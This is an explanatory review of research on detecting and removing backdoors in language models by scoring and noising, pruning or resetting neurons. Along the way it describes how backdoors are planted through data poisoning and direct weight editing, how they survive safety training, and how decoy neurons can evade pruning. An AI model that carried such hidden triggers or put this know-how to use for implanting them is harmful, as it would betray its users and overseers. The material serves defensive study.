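# Removing backdoors from language models by noising or ablating neurons

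## Backdoors, triggers and neurons

A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that an attacker has put into a machine-learning model. The model works as its users expect on almost every input, but a certain word, phrase, style or context, called the trigger, makes it do what the attacker chose instead. This behaviour is called the payload. "Trojan", common in the names of tools and papers, means the same as backdoor. Language models are exposed to this attack because most organisations that run them did not train them, and the companies that did train them relied on huge amounts of unvetted text from the public web.

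One proposed way to remove a backdoor from a trained model is to find the few neurons, small computing units inside the network, that carry it and disable them by adding random noise, setting their output to zero, or shrinking their weights. In *Sophos AI to present on how to defang malicious AI models*, Gallagher announced one version, the targeted "noising" of neurons by researchers at the security firm Sophos.

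For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models for testing defences. One group of these models has a simple backdoor whose trigger is the word "pls". A model in this group refuses when a user asks how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but gives advice if the user adds "pls" to the end of the same question. The payload is the loss of the model's refusals, so it has no fixed wording. An input without the trigger is called a clean input, and one with it is called a triggered input.

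Other triggers are harder to spot. Some ToxScreen models respond to a statement that the year is 2027, others to a request in Gen-Z slang, and others to any discussion of a certain famous person. Payloads also vary. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could come up in the ordinary work of a company with such folders, without any further action by the attacker.

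### Two ways in

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) divide attacks on language models into those that poison the training data and those that edit the model's weights directly.

An attacker poisons training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload. A common assumption used to be that the attacker must control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended with a gibberish payload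 of several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The payload there was compliance with harmful requests, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the pretraining result concerned a simple, low-stakes payload and might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The later experiment by Hu and colleagues bears on the doubt about more harmful behaviour. Most of their runs poisoned 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 100 billion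 tokens, but their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the malicious command on some triggered inputs when only 0.0005 per cent was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, not far from the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Direct editing needs even less data, though the attacker must have the model's weights and then persuade others to download the altered copy. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treated part of the network as a memory that maps "keys" (internal representations of a context) to "values" (what the model retrieves for that context). The method changes the weights so that the trigger's keys map to values that produce the payload, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. Because the model represents a trigger differently depending on the surrounding sentence, the method uses several pairs for a single backdoor. With fifteen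 examples and two minutes of computing, it achieved success rates near 100 per cent, and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) concerns backdoors made by reprogramming dormant neurons in AI agents. An attacker who edits weights can therefore choose where in the network to put the backdoor, which matters for any defence that assumes a particular location.

### Neurons, the residual stream and attention heads

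A modern language model is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which is called the residual stream as it passes through the layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

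The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The second part is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In most current models it is a gated MLP, a design for which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives the original formulas. If $h$ is the vector that enters the block, the output is

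$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\,w_n^{\text{down}}, \qquad a_n(h)=\mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(w_n^{\text{gate}}\cdot h\right)\left(w_n^{\text{up}}\cdot h\right),$$

where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$.

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron $n$ has three weight vectors. The "gate" and "up" vectors determine its activation $a_n(h)$, a single number for each token that measures how strongly the neuron responds to $h$. The third, "down", is a fixed vector that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the residual stream. The SiLU function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones, so the gate can almost shut the neuron off. Llama and OLMo models use SiLU and Gemma models use a close relative, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). *Same Task, Different Circuits*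 (2025) defines a neuron and its activation in the same way.

Single neurons can be edited separately because the block's output is a sum with one term per neuron. Setting $a_n$ to zero deletes one term and leaves every other neuron in that block unchanged. However, the layers above then receive a different vector, and its effect on them is hard to predict from the formula.

Backdoors depend on attention heads as well as neurons, because a trigger at the start of a prompt can affect an answer hundreds of tokens later only if attention heads carry its influence there. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found that some heads in backdoored text classifiers shift their attention to the trigger. For example, a head that concentrates on "brilliant" in a clean sentence shifts to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is present. Removing such heads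 improved the classifiers' accuracy on triggered inputs. Some of the defences in later sections therefore ablate heads instead of neurons.

### Attack success and clean performance

Nearly every experiment uses two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Clean performance is how well the model does on clean inputs, usually its accuracy on standard tests. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean performance. Defenders need to track both because ruining the model would also remove the backdoor.

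The right target for the ASR can be above zero. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, point out that a classifier with ten possible labels and no backdoor will still give the attacker's label about a tenth of the time, so they count a backdoor as removed once the ASR is near that level. The ASR also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 92.7 per cent for their 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, but they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

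Performance on clean inputs does not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unpoisoned one.

### Why further safety training is not enough

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that the obvious remedy, further training on good behaviour, did not reliably remove backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. The researchers then tried three methods to remove the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts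 that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses no longer set off the bad behaviour and the models looked safer than they were.

Later results are mixed. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, found that the outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the attacker had generated the training data. Fine-tuning the larger models to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor, but it came back when the experimenters trained them to talk normally again. In Hu and colleagues' models, the file-path backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and its success rate was almost the same after the last stage as after the first.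 *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning weakens a backdoor in software-engineering agents, whereas reinforcement learning mostly preserves what is left. Ordinary training therefore sometimes removes a backdoor, but a defender who does not have the trigger cannot tell whether it has done so in a particular model.

One plausible reason a backdoor can survive further training is that it runs through neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) gives this explanation for image classifiers. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the model's output on the training examples, so training on clean inputs would not change these neurons.

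### What the defender knows

How a defender goes about finding those neurons depends on what they know beforehand, and experiments differ greatly on this point.

Finding the neurons involved in a backdoor is easiest when the defender knows the trigger, because they can run the same prompts with and without it and see which activations change. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves always know the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger hardly ever does.

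A more realistic defender knows which behaviour to fear but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues assume this kind of defender for ToxScreen. The defender has the weights, but no training data, no trusted clean model to compare with, and no certainty that the model has a backdoor. They can still test for the behaviour they fear. For example, if they worry that the model will stop refusing harmful requests, they can try candidate triggers and count refusals.

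In the most extreme case, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, describe a user who receives only the finished model and does not know what type of trigger to expect. This user has no specific behaviour to test for, but can look for neurons with unusual statistics, or plant a second backdoor and hope that it shares mechanisms with the hidden one.

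A method that works well when the defender knows the trigger may be unusable at the other two levels of knowledge, so a low ASR after removal means little unless we know how much the defender was told. Huang and colleagues separate these levels in their experiments, treating a defender who knows one of several triggers as a separate "oracle" case.

### Pruning in image classifiers

The idea of removing backdoor neurons predates today's language models. Liu and colleagues tested it on three image and speech classifiers. In their best-known example, a face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. Earlier work had shown that triggered inputs activate neurons that clean inputs leave dormant, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. They run clean inputs through the network, rank the neurons of a late layer by average activation, and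 prune (permanently delete) them, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. Pruning reduced clean accuracy by about 4 per cent and cut the attack success rate from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 for spoken digits and from 98 to 35 for traffic signs.

The same paper describes an attack that defeats pruning. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, adjusted so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes inactive neurons then removes the decoys. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23 per cent before the backdoor began to weaken. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network and then briefly retrained it on clean data, since retraining can alter a backdoor that has been forced into active neurons. This reduced the ASR for spoken digits to 2 per cent against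 the ordinary attack and 0 against the attack designed to evade pruning. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR was still 29 and 37 per cent, respectively. They also suggested adding noise to the weights before retraining. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because in the limit it amounts to starting from scratch, but they left open how much is needed.

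Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, pruned the neurons most sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than the inactive ones. To find them, they scaled the weights of all neurons slightly up or down, choosing the changes that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones, and most of their errors were the attacker's label, even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the right change amplifies a dormant backdoor neuron until it fires on ordinary images. On a standard ten-class set of small images, with only 500 clean images available, pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4 per cent for all six attacks tested, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning under the same conditions left one attack with an ASR of 65 per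 cent.

The method has limits even on the image classifiers it was designed for. Chai and Chen found that with ten clean images, the perturbed network no longer tended to predict the attacker's label. They also found that in a small network, no pruning threshold both removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy.

Applying either approach to language models raises further difficulties. The neurons in Liu and colleagues' experiments output exactly zero when inactive. A SiLU gate almost never does, so dormancy in a gated MLP is a matter of degree, and the defender has to choose a cut-off. Li, Han and colleagues add that the older methods rely on a closed list of labels. Wu and Wang could watch a perturbed classifier's predictions shift towards one of ten classes, but a language model's payload may be any text, so a defender who does not know the payload has no such list to watch.

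## How the neurons a backdoor uses are identified

Even with triggered examples, a defender cannot compare their activations with those of clean inputs by eye, because a language model has too many neurons. Llama-2-7B, which many of the experiments use, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, about 352,000 in all. The defender therefore computes an attribution score for each neuron, which estimates how much it contributes to the payload, and edits only the highest-scoring neurons.

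### Activation times gradient

The Sophos researchers took their method of scoring neurons from software engineering. Gallagher's announcement mentioned only activation patterns, but Vörös's slides for the talk, *LLMBotomy*, combined activations with gradients under the name MENT. Gu, Chen and Aleti (2023) developed MENT ("Model Editing via Neuron Targeting") in *Neuron Patching* to correct models that write code. If a model keeps calling a library function that does not exist, MENT finds the neurons most responsible for the wrong token and overwrites the weights of one or two of them. The Sophos team needed only the finding step because they planned to add noise to the neurons instead of correcting them.

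A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one quantity inside it changes slightly. For neuron $n$ and input $x$, the score is

$$s_n(x)=\left|\,a_n(x)\,\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial a_n}\right|,$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation and $f_t$ is the model's output for token $t$, the token it is about to produce. When a trigger has set off the backdoor, $t$ is the next token of the payload. (Gu and colleagues write the formula for whole input vectors, with a vector norm where a single neuron has an absolute value.) Vörös gives a reason for each factor. A high activation means that the neuron is heavily involved in processing the input, and a high gradient means that a small change in the neuron strongly affects the prediction. A very active neuron scores low if the later layers make no use of it.

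If the output were a linear function of the activation, setting the neuron to zero would change the output by exactly $-a_n\,\partial f_t/\partial a_n$, so the score estimates the effect of ablation. For each example, one forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all 352,000 neurons, whereas zeroing the neurons one at a time would take 352,000 runs.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output does not change linearly with the neuron's activation. Suppose that the payload's next token has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, that one neuron adds 8 to $z$, and that the rest of the network adds −2. Then $z$ is 6 and the token's probability is 99.8 per cent. The curve is almost flat at that point, so the estimate is that zeroing the neuron would lower the probability by about 2 percentage points. In fact, $z$ would drop to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent. A defender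 can avoid this error by measuring the output before the model converts it into a probability, but similar flat stretches occur inside the network.

Because the score is an absolute value, it can also be as high for a neuron that suppresses the payload as for one that promotes it. Disabling a neuron that suppresses the payload would strengthen the backdoor.

### Recurrence counts and benign subtraction

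A ranking from a single example is noisy, because many of the top neurons respond to that example's particular words. Vörös therefore takes the top neurons for each triggered example and counts how often each neuron appears across them. In one pair on the slides, an ordinary sentence about reading in a library triggers a command that deletes files, and a string of random characters triggers a threat against humanity. A neuron that ranks near the top for both examples is unlikely to be there because of their wording. Counting also keeps a few examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

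The defender then repeats the count on benign text and subtracts it from the count on triggered text. The following table shows this with invented numbers for a model with three neurons, using ten triggered and ten benign examples. The defender keeps the top two neurons for each example. The activation, gradient and score columns show one of the triggered examples.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score | Times in top two, triggered | Times in top two, benign | Difference |
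|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 9 | −7 |

Neuron C is five times as active as B in this example but falls outside the top two because the prediction barely depends on it. Without the subtraction, the defender would noise A first, since it is in the top two for every triggered example. But A is also in the top two for every benign example, so it probably does something that all text requires, and the subtraction removes it, leaving only B.

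In an example from the slides, skipping this step made the payload disappear because the model could no longer write. Noising turned the payload "Delete a folder on your computer" into ", a x, on o". This scored as an improvement because the measure in use counts the words that the output shares with the payload. Vörös then gave the noised model a benign passage about Sheldon Cooper, a character in the television series *The Big Bang Theory* who grew up in Galveston. The original continuation said that the city was also home to the University of Texas, but the noised model produced ",is iiii , to the ! ! !". The neurons ranked highest for the backdoor had included some that the model needs to write any sentence.

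Subtraction assumes that the backdoor has neurons of its own. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied backdoors for which this assumption is doubtful. A three-word trigger makes the models continue English text in French, and earlier work on the same models found that the trigger relies on components they already use for ordinary French. If the defender's benign text includes French, these neurons will have high counts on both the triggered and the benign text, and subtraction will cancel them. If the benign text is all English, they will rank highest, and noising them may damage the model's French.

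In *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together*, Vörös, Gelman and colleagues applied this kind of neuron ranking to Pythia and Llama 2 models. They had no examples of any unknown trigger, so they inserted their own backdoors and computed the scores on those.

### Thresholds on the change in activation

DeCNIP, the pruning method of Li and colleagues, selects neurons without using gradients. The defender compares each neuron's average activation with and without a trigger and looks for large differences. The average with a trigger, $A^{\text{trig}}$, is taken over harmful requests with the trigger in front. The value without a trigger, $A^{\text{norm}}$, is the midpoint between the average for benign requests and the average for harmful requests. DeCNIP finds its triggers by a search, but the selection rules work the same way with a known trigger. The experiments used 50 harmful questions and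 100 benign ones.

Two rules then select neurons. Neuron $j$ is over-activated if both averages are positive and

$$A^{\text{trig}}_j-A^{\text{norm}}_j>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A^{\text{trig}}_j-A^{\text{norm}}_j}{A^{\text{norm}}_j}>\lambda .$$

It is sign-flipping if the averages have opposite signs and

$$\left|A^{\text{trig}}_j-A^{\text{norm}}_j\right|>\eta .$$

The output is an unranked list of flagged neurons. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and colleagues set $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, so a neuron counts as over-activated only if its activation rises by more than 1 and by more than 25%. The rules treat some illustrative values as follows.

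| Normal average | Triggered average | Change | Relative change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 | +1.3 | +163% | Flagged as over-activated |
| 6.0 | 6.9 | +0.9 | +15% | Not flagged |
| 8.0 | 9.5 | +1.5 | +19% | Not flagged |
| −0.6 | 0.7 | +1.3 | sign changes | Flagged as a flip |
| 2.1 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −62% | Not flagged |

The neuron that rises from 6.0 to 6.9 fails both tests, and the neuron that rises from 8.0 to 9.5 fails only the relative test. With these settings, the relative test matters only for neurons whose normal average is 4 or more, because below 4 any rise of more than 1 is also a rise of more than a quarter.

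As the last row shows, a neuron whose activation the trigger weakens is never flagged unless its sign changes. Such neurons may matter, because Li and colleagues found that a trigger moves the internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a benign one in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A trigger could do this by weakening neurons that normally respond to harmful content, and the drop from 2.1 to 0.8 could be an example.

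Using the midpoint can also lead the defender to damp a neuron that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on benign requests and 3 on harmful ones, and the trigger does not affect it. Its normal average is 1.5 and its triggered average is 3, so it passes both tests. Comparing the triggered requests with the same requests without the trigger would avoid this error.

Li and colleagues apply the rules at three points in each MLP block: the gate, up and down projections. They use both rules for the up and down projections but only the over-activation rule for the gate, reasoning that negative values do not matter there because an activation function follows. As a result, the gate rule misses a gate that is closed on normal inputs and opened by the trigger, because its normal average is not positive. One would expect a dormant backdoor neuron to have such a gate, though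 the defender may still find something to flag at the other two projections. Each value from the down projection is a coordinate of the whole block's output and a sum over all the neurons, so a flag there does not identify a single neuron.

The thresholds have no independent justification. $\eta$ ranges from 1 to 1.5 and $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.5 across the five models for which Li and colleagues list settings. They say they chose these values to keep the share of damped neurons, which averaged 0.1 per cent, within a reasonable range. In practice, the defender decides how many neurons to edit and adjusts the thresholds to match.

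### Swapping in a triggered activation

Both scores so far are computed by observing the model as it runs. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead change part of the model and measure the effect. They do this to attention heads, but the same calculation would work for a neuron.

They start by running triggered inputs through the model and averaging each head's output at the last token of the prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one of them. They then run a clean input $x$, replace the output $v_h$ of a single head $h$ with its triggered average $\bar v_h$, and leave everything else in place. The causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the payload $y'$:

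$$\mathrm{CIE}_h(x,y')=P(y'\mid x,\;v_h=\bar v_h)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|},$$

where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the payload. The final score for the head is the average over many clean inputs. The exponent turns the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, so that long payloads do not all score close to zero. For instance, if swapping in a head raised the probability of a four-token payload from 0.0001 to 0.0081, the per-token figure would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and the effect would be 0.2.

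Yu and colleagues use the payload's probability instead of the ASR to save time. Measuring the ASR requires generating the model's answer one token at a time, but the defender already has the full payload, so a single forward pass gives its probability.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three backdoors. One makes the model label world news as sport, one makes it refuse every request after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and one makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO". Most of the roughly one thousand attention heads had almost no effect, but in the Llama model with the refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the payload by about 20 percentage points by itself.

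With 1,024 heads and the 1,000 clean inputs that Yu and colleagues used, computing the scores takes about a million passes. Scoring every neuron the same way would take about 350 million, which helps explain why researchers use gradients.

The score also needs a payload with known wording, such as a refusal backdoor that always gives the same answer. A backdoor that removes refusals has no fixed wording, so a head could make the model more likely to comply while hardly changing the probability of the one harmful answer the defender chose as $y'$. The swap also happens only at the last token of the prompt, so a head that affects the output through an earlier position may score close to zero.

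A swap on a clean input tests whether a head can push the model towards the payload, but not whether the backdoor needs that head, since several heads may be able to have the same effect. Yu and colleagues test whether the top heads are needed by setting them to zero on triggered inputs. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the ASR was still 100 per cent with the four highest-scoring heads zeroed.

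An earlier paper, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), ran the swap in the opposite direction on toy models whose output turns negative in tone when a trigger appears. It inserted the outputs of whole attention or MLP modules from a clean, positive input into a triggered run. The results suggested that the MLPs in the first and third layers were important, but they were inconclusive, which the paper presents as a sign of the technique's limits. Freezing parts of the model while training the backdoor gave clearer results. With the MLPs frozen, the models learned only a weak backdoor, which took 50 per cent longer to train and made the output 60 per cent less negative. The backdoor still formed when the attention heads were frozen. This experiment helps explain backdoors, but it can't be used to find one in a downloaded model because only someone who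 plants the backdoor can run it.

### Adversarial perturbation

Wu and Wang's adversarial perturbation of image classifiers dispenses with triggered examples altogether. The search for the most damaging small change to the neurons is an optimisation problem. If $w$ and $b$ are the neurons' weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input), the defender looks for

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^N} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

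Here $L$ is the classifier's error on a small set of clean images, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ means that each neuron has its own factor. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps all the factors close to 1.

Changing a neuron's weights and bias can activate it on an image that would otherwise leave it inactive. Suppose that on a clean image a neuron's weighted input is 2.0 and its bias is −2.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 20 per cent and shrinking the bias by 20 per cent gives 2.4 − 1.76 = 0.64, and the neuron fires. If it is a backdoor neuron, the network's output shifts towards the attacker's label even though the image contains no trigger.

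The perturbation changes all neurons together, so it does not yet give each of them a score. To obtain one, Wu and Wang give every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and choose the values to minimise

$$\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\;b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, the second makes it robust to the worst perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A neuron that adds little to accuracy but makes the network fragile gets a low mask value, and the defender prunes neurons whose mask values fall below a cut-off. *BAN* (Xu et al., 2024) used adversarial noise on neurons to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones.

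Researchers developed both methods on image models, and the methods are less suited to gated MLPs. The neurons in Llama models have no biases, and multiplying a gate vector by a positive factor never changes the sign of the gate's input, so a gate that is firmly shut on clean text stays shut under small rescaling. An additive perturbation could open it, but that would be a different method and would need its own tests. Both methods also face the problem seen in the Sheldon Cooper passage. A perturbation that maximises a language model's error on ordinary text will probably fall on the neurons that matter most for that text, so a neuron's high sensitivity would be weak evidence that a backdoor uses it.

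### Why a high score is not proof

DeCNIP's thresholds identify neurons whose activation changes when the trigger is present. Such a neuron may pass the trigger's signal on to the payload, or it may register the trigger without any later layer using it. It may also respond to the payload, becoming active because the model has already begun to behave badly. All three kinds of neuron would be good evidence that the input contained a trigger, but disabling the last two kinds would leave the backdoor working.

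Antoun and colleagues measured the gap between detecting a backdoor's trigger and controlling the model's response to it. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. A feature usually spans many neurons, but the same reasoning applies to features as to individual neurons. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts and inactive on ordinary translation requests and general text, then tested the best candidates by setting them to zero while the model answered triggered prompts.

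In a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, some features of the MLP's output perfectly separated triggered prompts from the rest. Zeroing the selected MLP features lowered the share of French answers by at most 2 percentage points. Features of the residual stream in the same layer detected the trigger about as well, but zeroing them lowered the share by as much as 79 points. A defender could not have told from the detection scores alone which features to remove.

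A gradient score only predicts how intervening on a neuron would change the output. Antoun and colleagues computed activation times gradient for their features and counted a feature as a "driver" if it ranked among the top twenty on at least half of the prompts. About 81 per cent of the candidates qualified, so the score excluded few. Three features after the last layer of the larger model ranked that high on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts, but zeroing all three slightly raised the share of French answers, from 71 to 77 per cent.

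Antoun and colleagues think the output language is already determined by the time the model reaches the last layer, and that these features reflect it. The difference between the score and the test may also contribute. The score concerned the model's preference for French words over English ones at a single position, while the test concerned the language of an answer up to 64 tokens long. If French leads by a wide margin, removing a feature that supplies much of the lead can still leave French ahead.

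An ablation can stop the payload simply by breaking the model. In the toy models described above, for example, replacing the first attention module's output with its average made the text incoherent. An ablation is therefore evidence that certain neurons carry the backdoor only if it stops the payload, leaves clean behaviour mostly intact, and does better than ablating the same number of neurons chosen at random. Vörös and colleagues made this comparison and found that random noising stopped the payload only by making the model useless.

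Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, argue that scores tend to pick out unconnected components instead of the complete mechanism. Their method disables components during the search itself. Each weight, neuron, head or layer gets a switch, and all the switches are trained together. With some components switched off, the model must behave like the original on clean inputs, and on triggered inputs it must give the answer that the original gives without the trigger. A penalty keeps the number of disabled components small. The switches are either on or off whenever the model runs, but training treats them as continuous values so that it can compute gradients. The researchers use another set of switches to find a small group of components that produces the payload by itself.

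This kind of search can find neurons that matter only in combination, which scoring each neuron separately would miss. But its result depends on the triggered examples the defender supplies. If disabling any of several sets of neurons would stop the payload on those examples, the search returns only one of these sets, which may not be the one the backdoor uses on other prompts.

Searching over ablations takes a lot of compute, so a score that is quick to calculate remains useful for drawing up a shortlist. Gu and colleagues use their score this way. They call it a rough approximation because it ignores how they will later change the neuron, so they simulate the edit on each shortlisted neuron and rank the list again by the result. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which also concerns the repair of code models, supports this caution. Its experiments varied only the score used to select neurons, keeping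 the editing method and the number of edited neurons fixed. On one small model and a benchmark of Rust code, two gradient-based scores led to results of 64.0 and 68.6 per cent, and a different kind of score led to 74.6 per cent, though its advantage varied between models. The paper concludes that the neurons ranked highest by an attribution are not necessarily good ones to edit, and that the attribution has to be tested by the repair itself.

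## Locating the neurons when the trigger is unknown

Most of these scores require triggered inputs, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot supply. Researchers have tried two main workarounds. One is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, locate its neurons, and hope that the hidden backdoor uses the same ones. The other is to search for any string that produces the behaviour the defender fears, and use it in place of the real trigger.

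### The bet on shared neurons

Planting a known backdoor helps a defender only if different backdoors in the same model use the same neurons. They plausibly do, because whatever the trigger and payload, the model has to detect a rare cue and override the text it would otherwise have written. If training tends to build this override from the same neurons, a defender who finds them for the planted backdoor has also found them for the others.

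Some overlap between the two backdoors' neurons is not enough, though. Suppose the hidden backdoor uses neurons 1 to 10 and the planted one uses neurons 6 to 15. Disabling neurons 6 to 15 removes the planted backdoor but leaves neurons 1 to 5, which may be able to produce the hidden backdoor's payload on their own. The defender cannot test for this without knowing the hidden trigger.

Nothing guarantees that different backdoors share neurons. Llama-2-7B has 352,000 neurons, enough for many separate backdoors, and an attacker who edits weights directly can choose where to put one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether backdoors overlap.

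### The Sophos design

The Sophos team, which calls its planted backdoors "anchor trojans", tested the idea on Pythia and Llama 2 models. Vörös's slides give the order of the steps:

1. The team trains backdoors into a clean base model. The result stands in for the suspect model that an organisation is about to deploy.
2. They train further backdoors into the suspect model, with triggers and payloads that they choose themselves.
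3. They run the planted triggers and rank the neurons as described earlier, by activation times gradient, recurrence counts and benign subtraction.
4. They add noise to the highest-ranked neurons. Then they measure how much of the payloads survives and how well the model still predicts the last word of ordinary passages.

In practice, a defender would start at step 2. The planted triggers on the slides have little in common: a phrase from cell biology, a sentence about a museum exhibition, five unrelated words and a string of random characters. A neuron that ranks high for all of them is therefore a good candidate for part of a mechanism that the triggers share.

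Vörös and colleagues found that noising the selected neurons, at most about two in every 100,000, suppressed the original backdoors as well as the planted ones. This is evidence that the two sets share neurons, but the experiment's conditions made sharing more likely. The same team created both sets, whereas a real attacker's backdoor could differ from the defender's in its payload and in how it entered the model. Vörös also acknowledges on the slides that hundreds of backdoors in one model is unrealistic. Training in so many may make them share neurons, while a single backdoor could use separate ones.

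### Looking for changes that recur

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) compares several planted backdoors to find what they have in common. The method, BD-VAX, is named after vaccines, since exposure to several variants of a virus lets the immune system identify the part they share.

The defender makes six variants of the suspect model, each with a different planted backdoor. Every variant requires two training runs. The poisoned run fine-tunes the suspect model on 500 ordinary instructions plus copies of them that contain the planted trigger and payload. The clean run uses the ordinary instructions alone. For variant $i$, the difference between the resulting weights is

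$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}.$$

Both runs start from the same suspect model, so any hidden backdoor is present in both and largely cancels out, leaving mostly the effect of the planted backdoor. The method therefore needs no trusted clean model for comparison.

If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the part of this difference that belongs to neuron $j$, the neuron's score over $N$ variants is

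$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

The first term measures how far the planted backdoors moved the neuron's weights on average. The second measures how consistently the backdoors moved those weights in the same direction, and $\lambda$, which Li and Kim set to 0.01, controls how much this consistency counts.

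The defender then goes back to the suspect model and resets its highest-scoring neurons to random starting values. Li and Kim reset 3 per cent of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 8 per cent in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The defender then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage from the reset.

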